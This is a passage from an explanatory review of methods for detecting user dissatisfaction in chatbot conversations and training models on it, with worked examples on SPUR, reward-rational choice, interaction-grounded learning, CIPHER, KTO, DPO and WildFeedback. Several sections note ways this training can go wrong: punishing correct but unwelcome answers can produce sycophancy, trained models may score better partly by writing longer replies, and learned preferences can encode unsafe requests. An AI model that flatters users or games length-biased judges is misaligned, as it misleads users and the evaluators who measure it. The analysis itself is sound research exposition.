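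In the hard setting, the model had to label every follow-up message in a whole conversation, and accuracy fell to 41.6 per cent. Most of the messages in this set contained feedback, so flagging every message would again have been more accurate. Oddly, the model's accuracy was higher (55.4 per cent) when it also had to separate praise from complaints. Any correct answer to that harder question is also correct for the easier one, so the two figures can't come from the same set of answers. Precision in the hard setting was 61.1 per cent and recall was 35.9 per cent. The older prompt had higher precision (76.0 per cent) but lower recall (27.0 per cent).

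Suppose 500 out of 1,000 follow-up messages contain feedback. With a recall of 35.9 per cent, the detector finds about 180 of them and misses about 320. With a precision of 61.1 per cent, it flags about 294 messages in total, so about 114 are false alarms. Precision would be much lower in a log with less feedback. If only 100 of the 1,000 messages contained feedback, the detector would find about 36 of them. If it still wrongly flagged 114 out of every 500 messages without feedback, it would also raise about 205 false alarms, and roughly six out of seven flags would be wrong.

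A detector that misses most of the feedback probably doesn't miss it at random, so searching millions of conversations would only partly make up for the loss. Because "That's wrong" is easier to spot than a slightly reworded request, a training set built from detected feedback would contain too many blunt complaints and too few polite ones. False alarms do more direct harm, since each one may teach the model to change a reply that the user liked.

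### Swear words, prompts and learned rubrics

The cheapest detectors look for particular words. According to Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*, code that Anthropic accidentally leaked showed that its coding assistant, Claude Code, scans what users type for profanity, insults and phrases such as "so frustrating" and "this sucks", and appears to record that the user was negative. Alex Kim, an independent developer who analysed the code, told the magazine that this pattern matching costs practically nothing, whereas running a language model on every message would be expensive. Kim described the result as a "product health metric" that shows whether frustration rises or falls between releases and doesn't affect the assistant's replies.

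A crude detector can work fairly well for spotting a bad update. If it misses nine out of ten frustrated users both before and after the update, a doubling in the number it catches still suggests that something has gone wrong. The comparison fails if the mix of users changes. *Claude is cracking down on abusive users* (Caswell, 2026) reports research finding that one in three Americans swear at chatbots. A rule that relied on swearing would miss much of the other two-thirds' displeasure, and an influx of habitual swearers could look like a bad release. The rule could also misread people who swear because something worked better than they expected.

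Keyword rules become riskier when they change how an assistant behaves. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (Hao, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) uses them to help an assistant choose which of a user's remembered preferences to apply. Words such as "incorrect" or "redo" in the follow-up message count as −1, while "thanks" or "continue" can add up to +1. If the message is about a very different topic from the previous one, the system shrinks the score, because a change of topic is weak evidence about the last answer. The score changes only a numerical profile of the user, not the language model.

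Rules like these would misclassify ordinary messages. Someone who asks how to redo an undone change in a word processor isn't complaining, and "continue" may mean the reply stopped mid-sentence. "Thanks, but that's the wrong year" contains a word from the positive list and a complaint that a short list could easily miss. Hao and colleagues call their score a weak reward and limit how much it can change the profile when other causes are likely.

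A prompted language model can handle such messages better because it considers the whole sentence, and often the whole conversation. But the developer still has to describe what dissatisfaction looks like, and may describe it badly. *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models* (Lin, Neville and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPUR (Supervised Prompting for User satisfaction Rubrics), a method in which GPT-4 works out the description from examples.

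SPUR starts with a few hundred conversations that users rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. GPT-4 reads each conversation along with its rating and lists up to three reasons for the user's satisfaction or dissatisfaction. It then condenses these reasons, one batch at a time, into ten signs of satisfaction and ten of dissatisfaction. To score a new conversation, it checks for each of the twenty signs and rates the importance of those present from 1 to 10. The final score is the total for satisfaction minus the total for dissatisfaction. If a user thanks the assistant (6) but also corrects it (8) and repeats a request (5), the score is 6 − 13 = −7.

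Lin and colleagues tested SPUR on conversations with Bing Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, by predicting whether users gave a thumbs up or a thumbs down. They learned the rubric from about 400 conversations, 0.8 per cent of a set of 50,000. SPUR reached an F1 of 75.4 per cent, compared with 68.3 for GPT-4 with a plain prompt and 61.9 when the prompt included two rated conversations. The researchers think that two examples bias the model towards the few patterns they contain. A simple statistical model using embeddings scored 73.3, so SPUR had only a small lead over a method that is much cheaper to run. An existing reward model scored 52.7, which Lin and colleagues attribute to its training on feedback from people who weren't part of the conversation.

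Developers can also use the learned rubric to see why a conversation scored badly. For Bing Copilot, a large share of the dissatisfaction came from inaccurate information. In a set of conversations about bookings, more of it came from users having to search for options themselves or settle for something they liked less. Rubrics learned separately for three sets of task conversations raised F1 by 9.2 to 20.8 per cent over the Copilot rubric, so a rubric for a general chatbot may work poorly in a booking service.

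A later test of SPUR on the same three sets, in *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025), was less favourable. On one set, SGD, all of SPUR's scores were below 50 per cent, whereas Lin and colleagues had reported an F1 of 72.6. But unlike the earlier test, the later one included neutral users. SPUR has no category for them, so the researchers had to count any score close to zero as neutral.

SPUR was also too expensive to run on every Bing Copilot conversation, as there had already been more than five billion. Lin and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 label a sample for two of the signs, gratitude and negative feedback, and trained small classifiers to copy its labels. They ran the classifiers in the live product for a week and found that users gave more of their positive feedback with the thumbs buttons and more of their negative feedback in words, so a developer who looked only at the buttons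 would have thought users were happier than they were.

SPUR shares a weakness with the rating buttons because it learns what dissatisfaction looks like from people who press them. People who never rate replies may express annoyance quite differently, and if SPUR misread them, testing it against other people's ratings wouldn't reveal the error.

### Displeasure that doesn't show in the text

Annotators can only label feedback they can see. To find out how much they miss, researchers need to ask the users. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used 107 English conversations with ChatGPT in which the users themselves had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. The task was to pick out the user messages that came straight after such a reply, which made up 17.8 per cent of the 824 user messages.

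Saito and colleagues measured precision at every level of strictness and combined the results into one figure, the area under the precision–recall curve. Random guessing would score 17.8 per cent on average. GPT-5.1, a much newer model than GPT-4o-mini, scored 25.9 per cent from the user's message alone and 26.1 per cent with two examples in its prompt. Liu and colleagues had tested whether a model could find feedback that human readers had found, whereas Saito and colleagues included people who were dissatisfied but wrote nothing to show it, so the results don't show that newer models are worse at recognising complaints.

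GPT-5.1 did worse when it was also given the reply that the user was reacting to, scoring 19.9 per cent without examples. Saito and colleagues think it sometimes mistakes a change of subject for annoyance. In one case, the assistant had explained how to write a search function, and the user's next message was just the name of another function, "displaySearchResults(results)". The user wasn't dissatisfied, but GPT-5.1 classified the message as dissatisfied when it was given the assistant's reply as well.

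The user's previous message was more helpful, at least for methods that look for unusual behaviour. One such method converts messages into embeddings and flags those that lie far from their neighbours. It scored 20.0 per cent when it had only the latest message and 32.8 per cent when it also had the one before. In one example, a user asked for an Instagram bio for an Apple Watch shop and then wrote "SHORTER". A single word gives a detector little information, but the sudden change from a full request to one word is noticeable. The messages expressing dissatisfaction that became easier to detect with the previous message averaged 10.4 words, compared with 27.6 for those that stood out under several versions of the test.

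Small models trained on part of the data did about as well. One scored 33.1 per cent from the user's message alone and 32.0 per cent from the assistant's reply alone, so it predicted dissatisfaction almost as well without seeing the user's reaction. Because there were so few conversations, the results varied by several points depending on which messages the researchers set aside for testing, and the ranking of the best methods could easily change.

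Knowing the user's standards may help more than reading the message more closely. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses ratings that 90 people gave to 6,474 replies in Chinese-language conversations while planning meals, gifts, trips or courses of study, and counts a rating of 3 or less out of 5 as dissatisfaction. The detectors used the conversation up to and including the reply, but not what the user wrote next. An LLM judge with a plain prompt reached an F1 of 0.17 for spotting dissatisfied turns, and a SPUR-style rubric reached 0.30.

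The best result, 0.37, came from a judge with notes on how the same person had rated replies in other kinds of task. The notes recorded what separated a 3 from a 4 for that person, and the researchers also adjusted the scores to match how generously the person usually rated. A developer can do this only for the minority of users who have already rated a fair number of replies.

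## Working out what a reaction says about the output

A detector can find a complaint without identifying its cause. Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "How do I get my deposit back?", reads the reply and writes, "That's no use." The reply may have given the wrong deadline. The user may have meant the deposit on a hire car, while the reply was about a rented flat. They may have wanted a letter to send rather than an explanation, or they may have changed their mind about moving out. Or the reply may have been correct but unwelcome, because the landlord can keep the money.

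Only the wrong deadline means that the model made a factual error. If the request was unclear, the model should ask the user to clarify it, and the wish for a letter may be one person's taste. The last two causes give no reason to change the reply. A developer who wants to train on the complaint has to infer its cause, considering both how common each possible cause is and how well it explains the complaint.

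### How often a complaint means a wrong answer

In an invented example, 20 per cent of a model's replies are wrong, 10 per cent are right but unwelcome, and 70 per cent are right and welcome. Users complain about 50 per cent of the wrong replies, 40 per cent of the unwelcome ones and 5 per cent of the welcome ones. A thousand replies then produce 175 complaints.

| | Replies | Complaints | No complaint |
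|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Right but unwelcome | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Right and welcome | 700 | 35 | 665 |
| Total | 1,000 | 175 | 825 |

Since 100 of the 175 complaints are about wrong answers, a complaint means a wrong answer 57 per cent of the time. This is an application of Bayes' rule, which multiplies how common each cause is by how often it produces the effect, then divides by the total for all the causes:

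0.20 × 0.50 / (0.20 × 0.50 + 0.10 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.05) = 0.10 / 0.175 = 0.57

The complaint is useful evidence because it raises the chance that the answer was wrong from 20 to 57 per cent. But if a developer punished every reply that drew a complaint, 43 per cent of the punished replies would be right. Among right answers, unwelcome ones would be punished most often, at 40 per cent of the time, which is almost as often as wrong answers. This is one way training can produce sycophancy.

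A complaint also becomes weaker evidence of a wrong answer as a model improves. If only 5 per cent of replies are wrong and 85 per cent are right and welcome, and each kind of reply draws complaints at the same rate as before, 23 per cent of complaints are about wrong answers. A training rule that helped an early version of a model could therefore harm a later one.

The wording of a complaint can make it much more reliable as a sign that the answer was wrong. Suppose that 60 of the 100 complaints about wrong answers point to a specific error, but only 6 of the 75 complaints about right answers do. Then 91 per cent of the complaints that point to a specific error are about wrong answers, compared with 37 per cent of the rest.

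Logs from real products don't record why a user complained. Liu and colleagues checked one possible cause, that the model had refused to do what the user asked. They found refusals by grouping replies from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M by their embeddings, and compared replies that drew complaints or praise with a random sample. About 2.5 per cent of the LMSYS replies were refusals, and fewer than 1 per cent of the WildChat ones. The share was about the same whether users complained or not, so refusals explain few of the complaints in these logs. Other unwelcome replies, such as telling a tenant that the landlord can keep the deposit, could still explain many.

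The request also affects how people react. In LMSYS, both praise and complaints followed slightly more toxic requests than average, but in WildChat only praise did. The WildChat requests that led to praise also scored much higher for creativity than random ones (0.546 against 0.236) and lower for technical accuracy (0.128 against 0.220). A developer who rewarded praise would therefore reward some kinds of task more than others and learn less about the tasks where accuracy matters most.

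It may not be clear which reply a user is reacting to. Liu and colleagues assumed it was always the latest one, but acknowledged that users sometimes want to revise an earlier answer.

### Treating a reaction as a choice

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) offers a general formula for this kind of inference. The paper is about robots, which people can push, correct, instruct or switch off. It treats each reaction as a choice, which is informative because the person could have done something else. Someone who switches off a robot could have left it running, so they probably thought stopping was better than what the robot was about to do.

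To use the formula, a designer lists the options the person had and decides which robot behaviour each one stands for. Switching the robot off stands for what it has done so far followed by standing still, while leaving it on stands for its whole plan. If R(c) is how good the behaviour behind option c is for the person, the probability that they choose c is:

P(c) = e^(β × R(c)) / the sum of e^(β × R(c′)) over every option c′

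The noise parameter β describes how reliably people choose the best option. If β is zero, they choose at random, so their reactions carry no information. If it is very large, they almost always choose the best option. With two options and β set to 1, the formula for these choices is the same one that reward models use for preference pairs. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that people's choices fall short of the best by some average amount and are otherwise as random as possible. A larger shortfall means a smaller β.

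The developer can then use Bayes' rule to infer the person's values from their choice. Suppose a coding agent is about to rewrite a file, and the developer thinks the rewrite is equally likely to be two points better or two points worse for the user than stopping. The user stops the agent. If β is 1, the probability that the rewrite was worse than stopping rises from 50 to 88 per cent. If β is 0.25, because people often stop this agent for no good reason, it rises only to 62 per cent. At that lower β, it would take four independent stops to reach 88 per cent.

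The options a person passed up can also clarify what their message means. Jeon and colleagues give the example of telling a robot not to go into the water. A robot that stood still would be obeying, but someone who wanted it to stand still would have said so. The same reasoning applies to the user who asked whether water is wet and complained, "I said YES or NO only." If they thought the answer should be NO, they could have said that, so the complaint is, if anything, weak evidence for YES.

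Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings also need careful interpretation. Jeon and colleagues interpret punishing a robot as a preference for what the person expected over what the robot did. They base this on studies in which people rewarded or punished a robot according to how well it did compared with their expectations. On this view, a user accustomed to a better model might vote down a reply that would have pleased them a year earlier.

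Users also choose what kind of reaction to give. Someone who closes a chat when a five-word correction would have fixed the reply may have decided that the conversation wasn't worth continuing. But this inference only works if the user thought of correcting the reply. Jeon and colleagues warn that designers have to guess which options users considered, and that a wrong guess can lead to wrong conclusions about what those users want.

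The noise parameter allows for people sometimes choosing an option that is worse by their own standards, but it doesn't solve the problem of unwelcome truths. A tenant who dislikes correct advice about a deposit may be expressing their feelings accurately, and more complaints like this would only make the system more confident that the advice was bad. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with a wrong model of people may learn a worse objective than a designer could have written by hand.

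### Learning what a reaction means from scratch

Reward-rational choice requires a designer to say what each reaction means. In *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (2021), Xie, Langford and colleagues asked whether a system could learn this itself. One of their examples is a smart speaker whose owner has their own ways of showing pleasure or annoyance. The system observes a situation, acts and gets a reaction, but no score. The researchers assume that each reaction reflects a hidden reward of 1 or 0.

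The system learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) together with a decoder, which turns each reaction into an estimated reward between 0 and 1. It can't simply maximise the estimated reward, because a decoder that interpreted every reaction as pleasure would get a perfect score. Xie and colleagues instead maximise the policy's lead over one that they know to be bad, such as choosing at random. The lead works out as:

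(V − V_bad) × D

Here V is the share of actions that the policy gets right, and V_bad is the share that the bad policy gets right. D is the decoder's average output after right actions minus its average output after wrong ones, so it is positive if the decoder tends to score pleased reactions higher than displeased ones.

The formula also shows how pleasure and displeasure can get swapped. Multiplying two negative numbers gives a positive one, so a policy that is worse than random also gets a positive lead if the decoder has the reactions backwards. The speaker would then choose outputs that annoy its owner and count the owner's groans as signs of success.

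Xie and colleagues show that the system can avoid this under three assumptions. The reactions must contain information about the hidden reward. They must also depend only on that reward, so that the owner shows pleasure the same way whatever they asked for and whatever the speaker did. Finally, the bad policy must be bad enough.

The last assumption lets the system tell pleasure from displeasure. If only one of ten possible actions is right, random choice succeeds 10 per cent of the time. A perfect policy with a perfect decoder leads random choice by (1 − 0.1) × 1 = 0.9. A policy that is always wrong, with a decoder that is exactly backwards, leads by (0 − 0.1) × (−1) = 0.1, so the system selects the correct solution. With only two actions, random choice succeeds half the time and both solutions score 0.5, so the system can't tell them apart. A chatbot that is already right 80 per cent of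 the time would be unsuitable as the bad policy, because the correct solution would score 0.2 and the backwards one 0.8.

Xie and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits. The system guessed which digit a picture showed. The reaction was a picture of a one if the guess was right and a zero if it was wrong, but the system was not told which meant success. After 60,000 examples, it identified 82.2 per cent of digits correctly, compared with 85.6 per cent for a system that was told whether each guess was right and 90.6 per cent for one trained on the correct labels.

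Sorting the reactions into groups doesn't always work, though it would have been enough in that test. Xie and colleagues describe ten versions of the task, each with a different digit as the sign of success. In one, a right guess produces a picture of a three and a wrong guess produces a picture of any other digit. If the system guesses at random, all ten digits appear equally often as reactions in every version. The reactions alone can't show which digit means success, so the system has to compare them with its guesses.

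The assumption that reactions depend only on the hidden reward is implausible for a chatbot, since people respond differently to a good joke and a good tax calculation. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-inclusive Feedback* (2022) relaxes this assumption by letting the reaction also depend on the system's action, but not on the context. In a recommender system the context includes the user, so the method still assumes that users who are equally satisfied with an item react to it in the same way.

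In *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)*, Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues (2022) allow people to show satisfaction in different ways, but assume that each person shows it in the same way for all content. They simulated 100 users who expressed approval or disapproval with 100 words. Half the users gave every word the opposite meaning from the other half. The method correctly separated both the users and the words into two groups.

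The method looks for reactions that depend strongly on what the user saw. Suppose a service shows each of ten pictures equally often. If a user's reaction raises the probability that they saw a particular picture from 10 per cent to more than 20 per cent, the method treats the reaction as a sign of strong feeling. Otherwise it assumes the user was indifferent.

Strong feelings about an output can be positive or negative. When Maghakian and colleagues allowed only two hidden states, satisfied and not satisfied, their method sometimes optimised for obviously negative reactions. On data from an image recommendation service with hundreds of millions of users, it produced 34 per cent more dislikes than the service's existing system. They then used three states (pleased, indifferent and displeased) and specified that certain reactions were definitely negative. This version did about as well as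 the existing system, which used a reward that engineers had designed by hand, although the estimate for dislikes was imprecise.

### Using one trusted signal as an anchor

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, also rely on a signal with a known meaning, but use it to interpret a dozen or so other behaviours. They studied Twitter notifications, which users could open, reply to, share or ignore. None of these actions proves that a user valued the notification, since people also reply to posts that make them angry. But users could also press "See less often", and the researchers assumed that nobody did this to a notification they valued.

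Suppose, for example, that the anchor is a "See less often" button, which people press on 2 per cent of the notifications they don't value and never on the ones they do. If they press it on 0.5 per cent of the notifications they reply to, they didn't value a quarter of those. The developer can repeat the calculation for every behaviour without asking anyone what they valued.

The calculation goes wrong if the behaviour itself makes people more likely to press "See less often". Milli and colleagues found that people were more likely to press it after opening a notification, probably because they needed to see what the notification was about. Their first model assumed that the behaviours were related only through the notification's value, and it produced impossible negative probabilities for most of them. Their second model accounted for people having to open a notification before replying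 to it, but not for the link between opening it and pressing "See less often". Adding this link changed the results completely.

| What the user did | Chance they valued it, without the link | With the link |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked it in the notifications tab | 31.6% | 65.2% |
| Opened it from the phone's home screen | 44.2% | 68.5% |
| Watched a video | 25.4% | 77.2% |
| Followed a link | 32.0% | 83.6% |
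| Replied | 57.0% | 93.2% |

The model started from a 50 per cent chance that a user valued a notification, so without the link it treated watching a video as a sign that they didn't. When a user spent a long time in the app after opening a notification from the home screen, the final model estimated a 90.6 per cent chance that they valued it. The estimate was only 64.1 per cent if they clicked it in the notifications tab, where they were already using the app.

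These percentages are less certain than they look. Milli and colleagues had no record of what users valued, so they judged the model by whether its results made sense. They added the missing link after seeing results that didn't make sense. They also had to assume that none of the notifications sent at random were valuable and that half of those chosen by an algorithm were.

The anchor determines what the model measures. Milli and colleagues considered Twitter's "Favorite" button a poor anchor because people also used it to bookmark posts or end conversations. A chatbot's thumbs-down might work as an anchor for displeasure, but not for error, because people also vote down correct answers. To learn which reactions indicate errors, a developer would need a signal tied to correctness, such as a failed software test or an expert's check of a sample of replies.

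### Turning edits into a description of a preference

Edits show, at least in part, what a user wanted instead. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways a developer can use the same edit. The developer can train the model to imitate the edited text, use it and the original as a preference pair, or count the changes and train the model to reduce that number.

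Each use of an edit depends on a different assumption. Imitation works best if the user fixed everything that needed fixing, but someone in a hurry may fix only the worst sentence. A preference pair requires only that the edited version be better than the original. In tests with simulated users, Misra and colleagues got better results by combining kinds of evidence than by using any one alone. They assume that edits are of reasonable quality because people make them for their own use. But a job applicant who changes "two years' experience" to "five" may be making a false claim to improve their chances.

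None of these uses explains why the user made the change. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) had a language model write the explanation. Their method, CIPHER, keeps a list of past tasks with a short description of what the user seemed to want in each. When a new task arrives, CIPHER finds the most similar past tasks, combines their descriptions and adds the result to the prompt. If the user edits the output substantially, the language model compares the two versions and writes a new description, such as "bullet points" or "informal tone". If the user changes little or nothing, CIPHER keeps the description it just used.

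Gao and colleagues keep the language model's weights fixed throughout because training a separate model for every user would be expensive and could undo the results of safety testing, and because users can read and correct a written description.

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on summaries and emails, with GPT-4 playing a user whose preferences depended on the type of document. For example, this user wanted encyclopedia articles summarised as bullet points and news reports as children's stories. CIPHER had no access to the document types or the preferences. The user's effort was measured as the number of tokens they inserted, deleted or replaced over 200 tasks. Compared with no learning, the best versions of CIPHER reduced this by 31 per cent for summaries and 73 per cent for emails.

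CIPHER learned some preferences more slowly than others. For film reviews, the user wanted direct and concise questions and answers. By the 12th task, CIPHER had recorded only a preference for clear and concise writing, but by the 123rd it had added the question-and-answer format. It also wrongly recorded a preference for bullet points in scientific abstracts by the 20th task and still had it at the 193rd. CIPHER may have picked this up from the encyclopedia articles.

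Gao and colleagues also tried learning a single description for all of the user's documents. For summaries, this increased the user's edits from about 48,300 tokens without learning to about 57,900 or 65,200, depending on how the system learned the description. Someone who wants news retold for children doesn't want their research notes in the same style. For emails, a single description reduced the edits by 14 to 21 per cent.

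The evidence from real people is thin. The researchers recruited seven evaluators through their personal networks to compare 15 pairs of summaries. In 73.3 per cent of cases, the evaluators preferred CIPHER's summary to one from a method that put past edits directly into the prompt. Three people also edited summaries to match preferences the researchers gave them. They changed an average of 211 tokens in CIPHER's summaries, compared with 98 in summaries by a system that was given the preferences. But it is easier for people to follow someone else's preferences consistently than their own, which can change and which they may not be able to describe.

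### Keeping a lesson with one user

CIPHER's mistakes affect one person, who can correct them. If a developer trains a shared model on the same edits, any mistakes affect everyone who uses it. According to Misra and colleagues, edits by one person or a particular group can teach a model their preferences, while edits by many people can teach it more general ones. Some corrections in the pooled data may still reflect only individual preferences.

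Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore had Gemini-3-Flash, a Google language model, classify each case of negative feedback in their 2026 study as general or personal. Feedback was general if it identified a factual error, a flaw in logic, a safety problem or crucial missing information. It was personal if it was purely a matter of taste, such as "Make it shorter", or depended on that user's circumstances. Gemini classified only 47.9 per cent as general, so a shared model trained on all the feedback would have learned from more personal feedback than general.

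A human annotator checked 165 of the model's verdicts and judged 142 correct and 12 incorrect, but didn't know the subject well enough to judge the other 11. The annotator could see the model's verdict and reasoning, which may have made agreement more likely. The check also depended on the researchers' definition of general feedback. If nearly everyone found a model's replies too long, "Make it shorter" would be useful feedback for all users, but it would still count as personal under that definition.

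When 50 people each shorten one reply, the developer has a reason to consider changing the default length. One person shortening 50 replies shows only what that person likes, so it's better to count the users who react than the reactions. The developer also has to compare that count with the number of users who left similar replies unchanged, although some of them may have disliked the length and said nothing.

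If users are divided, a new default will please some and annoy others. Many people who ask for a pasta recipe might add that it should be vegan, and many others might want meat. The model could learn in general to ask about diet or offer both versions, and keep each person's answer in the notes for that person. A preference may also apply to only one kind of task, as with the simulated user who wanted different styles for different documents.

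Complaints about facts should be handled differently from preferences. If a user says a reply gives the wrong dose of a medicine, the developer should check the claim and, if it's right, correct the model for everyone. If the dose was right and the user just didn't like it, the complaint shouldn't change the shared model or go into the user's notes as a preference, because those notes could lead the model to give that user an unsafe dose the next time they ask.

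## Training on logged conversations

After choosing which logged reactions to act on, a developer can train the model on them in several ways, which differ in how much of each reaction they use. Some methods keep only a label, good or bad. Others have a model write a better reply with the complaint in its prompt, or compare the probability of each word with and without the complaint. These get more information from a complaint, but they depend on a model interpreting it correctly.

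### Training on good and bad labels

A thumbs-down only labels one reply as bad. Most methods of training on human judgement need preference pairs, in which one reply is marked as better than another, and users rarely produce these. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu et al., 2024) introduced a method that needs only single replies, each labelled good or bad. The name stands for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge gains and losses against a reference point.

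KTO keeps a frozen copy of the model from before training, called the reference model. For each reply in the data, it calculates

r = log(probability under the model being trained / probability under the reference model)

This is 0 before training starts, 0.69 once training has doubled the reply's probability, and −0.69 once training has halved it. KTO then compares r with z, an estimate of how far the model has drifted from the reference model overall. The loss, which is the number that training tries to reduce, is

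- for a good reply: w_good × (1 − σ(β × (r − z)))
- for a bad reply: w_bad × (1 − σ(β × (z − r)))

Here σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), the same curve that turns score differences into probabilities in a reward model. The constant β sets how quickly the curve flattens, and the weights w set how much good and bad examples count. Training reduces the loss by making good replies more likely and bad ones less likely. The z term discourages changes that raise the probability of a good reply but also make the model drift everywhere else, because z then rises along with r and the loss barely falls.

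The curve is steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends, which gives some protection against wrong labels. If a user presses thumbs-up by mistake on a garbled reply, other examples teach the model to avoid garbled text, so r falls for this one. Once β × (r − z) reaches −5, the example has about 1/38 of the influence it had at zero. But every reply starts at zero, so a wrong label initially has as much influence as a right one. Ethayarajh and colleagues also warn that KTO can ignore examples that are correct but hard to learn.

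The weights compensate for a shortage of praise. When there is one good reply for every ten bad ones, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend counting each good reply 10 to 15 times as much as a bad one. WildChat has one message of praise for every 21 re-attempts with feedback, so by the same rule each message of praise would count about 21 to 31 times as much as a re-attempt. Every grateful user would then have a large effect on the model, including users who thanked it for complying with an improper request.

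In one test, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90 per cent of the good examples, and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained with KTO still did better than one trained on the full set of pairs. In another, they kept only one reply per request, which removed 72 per cent of the data. The KTO model's win rate was 63.1 per cent, against 60.0 per cent for the model trained on pairs, though the margins of error overlap. The labels in both tests came from splitting existing preference data, so they were probably cleaner than labels that a detector extracts from conversations.

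In a 2024 study, Don-Yehiya and colleagues used extracted labels to select 8,448 replies that users in LMSYS-Chat-1M had praised, and fine-tuned three base models to imitate them. For each model, a human annotator compared 100 pairs of replies without knowing which version had written which, and preferred the fine-tuned version in 69 to 81.5 per cent of cases. The researchers then trained the largest model, Mistral 7B, further with KTO. As bad examples, they used only replies in which users had directly pointed out an error, and they discarded some of these to balance the good and bad examples. The table shows how often three automatic judges preferred each trained version of Mistral 7B to the base model.

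| Training data | GPT-4 | Eurus | FsfairX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random chats | 75% | 64% | 68% |
| Praised replies | 78% | 70% | 72% |
| Praised replies, then KTO with complaints | 79% | 74% | 75% |

Most of the improvement depends little on feedback, because imitating almost any chat makes a base model a better assistant. Training on praised replies instead of random ones added 3 to 6 points. Using the complaints in the KTO stage added another 1 to 4, though part of that gain could come from the extra training.

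A label also applies to the whole reply. If a user complains about "YES, water is wet", KTO makes the entire reply less likely, including the YES. With thousands of examples, the model may learn that bad replies tend to contain unrequested words, but no single example shows which part the user disliked.

### Turning a complaint into a preference pair

A better reply to the same request would show what was wrong. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, a method that trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It calculates r for both replies, as KTO does, and the loss is

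−log σ(β × (r_chosen − r_rejected))

This is the loss for training a reward model, with β × r in place of the reward model's score. In the water example, both replies have an r of 0 before training, so σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the chosen "YES" and halves that of the longer reply, the difference in r is 1.39. With β at 0.1, σ rises to 0.53 and the loss falls to 0.63. The loss depends only on the difference, so it also falls when both replies become less likely, provided the rejected reply's probability drops by a larger factor.

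Logs contain few ready-made pairs of rejected and chosen replies. In *DRIFT*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found 491 conversations in which a dissatisfied user got a revised reply and was then satisfied, or 0.55 per cent of the WildChat conversations they examined. Developers therefore need a model to write most of the chosen replies.

*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) built a preference dataset from WildChat. GPT-4o used 18 criteria adapted from SPUR to search 148,715 conversations for signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction, and found them in about 12.8 per cent. Its agreement with human annotators on dissatisfaction was only moderate (kappa 0.50). GPT-4o then summarised what each user seemed to want, such as concise and direct answers.

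Shi and colleagues made the pairs in two ways. In the first, the rejected reply was the one the user had complained about, and GPT-4o wrote the chosen reply with the summary in its instructions. This produced 20,281 pairs. In the second, the model being trained wrote both replies, the chosen one with the summary and the rejected one without it. These pairs are closer to on-policy data, but the user never saw either reply. The models being trained were also smaller than GPT-4o and followed the summaries less reliably. When GPT-4o judged a sample against the users' preferences, it rated the chosen reply above the rejected one in over 70 per cent of its own pairs, compared with about half of the smaller models'. The researchers discarded the smaller models' failed pairs but kept all of GPT-4o's.

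They fine-tuned three models on the chosen replies and then applied DPO. For comparison, they trained the same models on requests from UltraFeedback, a widely used collection, with GPT-4o picking the better reply. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 questions on which an LLM judge compares a model's answers with reference answers. The figures correct for the judge's bias toward long answers.

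| Model | Before training | GPT-4o's replies: WildFeedback | GPT-4o's replies: UltraFeedback | Own replies: WildFeedback | Own replies: UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3 | 24.3% | 34.9% | 32.5% | 29.0% | 27.2% |
| Llama 3 | 22.9% | 34.2% | 32.2% | 30.1% | 28.8% |
| Qwen 2 | 28.7% | 39.4% | 40.6% | 42.6% | 38.3% |

Models trained on WildFeedback scored 1.3 to 4.3 points higher than those trained on UltraFeedback in five of the six comparisons, but training on UltraFeedback also produced most of the gain over the original models. Even the difference between the two may not come from the users' complaints, since WildFeedback's requests are longer and come from real conversations.

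Shi and colleagues also compared the models on 540 requests from WildChat users whose conversations were not in the training data. Llama 3 trained on GPT-4o's WildFeedback pairs beat the version trained on UltraFeedback 45.5 per cent of the time and lost 38.8 per cent. Its win rate rose to 50.8 per cent when the judge was also given the summary of what the user wanted. This test favours WildFeedback, because the researchers chose requests with typical preferences and wrote the summaries in the same way as for training.

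An inferred preference can also be harmful. If someone asks for unfiltered answers, the summary will record that preference. Shi and colleagues added the instruction "The response should be safe" when generating chosen replies, but acknowledge that this isn't foolproof.

### Keeping the complaint only as a label

DRIFT uses the same conversations but does not use a stronger model to write the chosen replies. It first trained Qwen2.5 models on the 491 ready-made pairs, then repeated two steps. The current model wrote a new reply to each request that had led to a complaint, with the complaint and an instruction to improve in its prompt. DPO then trained the model to prefer this reply to the one the user had complained about. Each round started from the improved model, so the chosen replies could improve too.

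After two rounds of training on about 11,000 complaints, the 7-billion-parameter model's score on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from WildChat, rose from 48.66 to 51.69. The 14-billion-parameter model's score rose from 55.08 to 58.30. The smaller model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose by 8.95 points, but by only 3.0 points after correction for length. Its replies to the WildBench requests also grew by about a tenth, so it seems to have gained partly by writing more.

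Wang and colleagues then left the complaint and the instruction out of the prompt, so the model answered the original request again. After two rounds, the smaller model scored 51.04 on WildBench, almost as high as with the complaint. The users' complaints therefore contributed little beyond identifying which old replies to reject.

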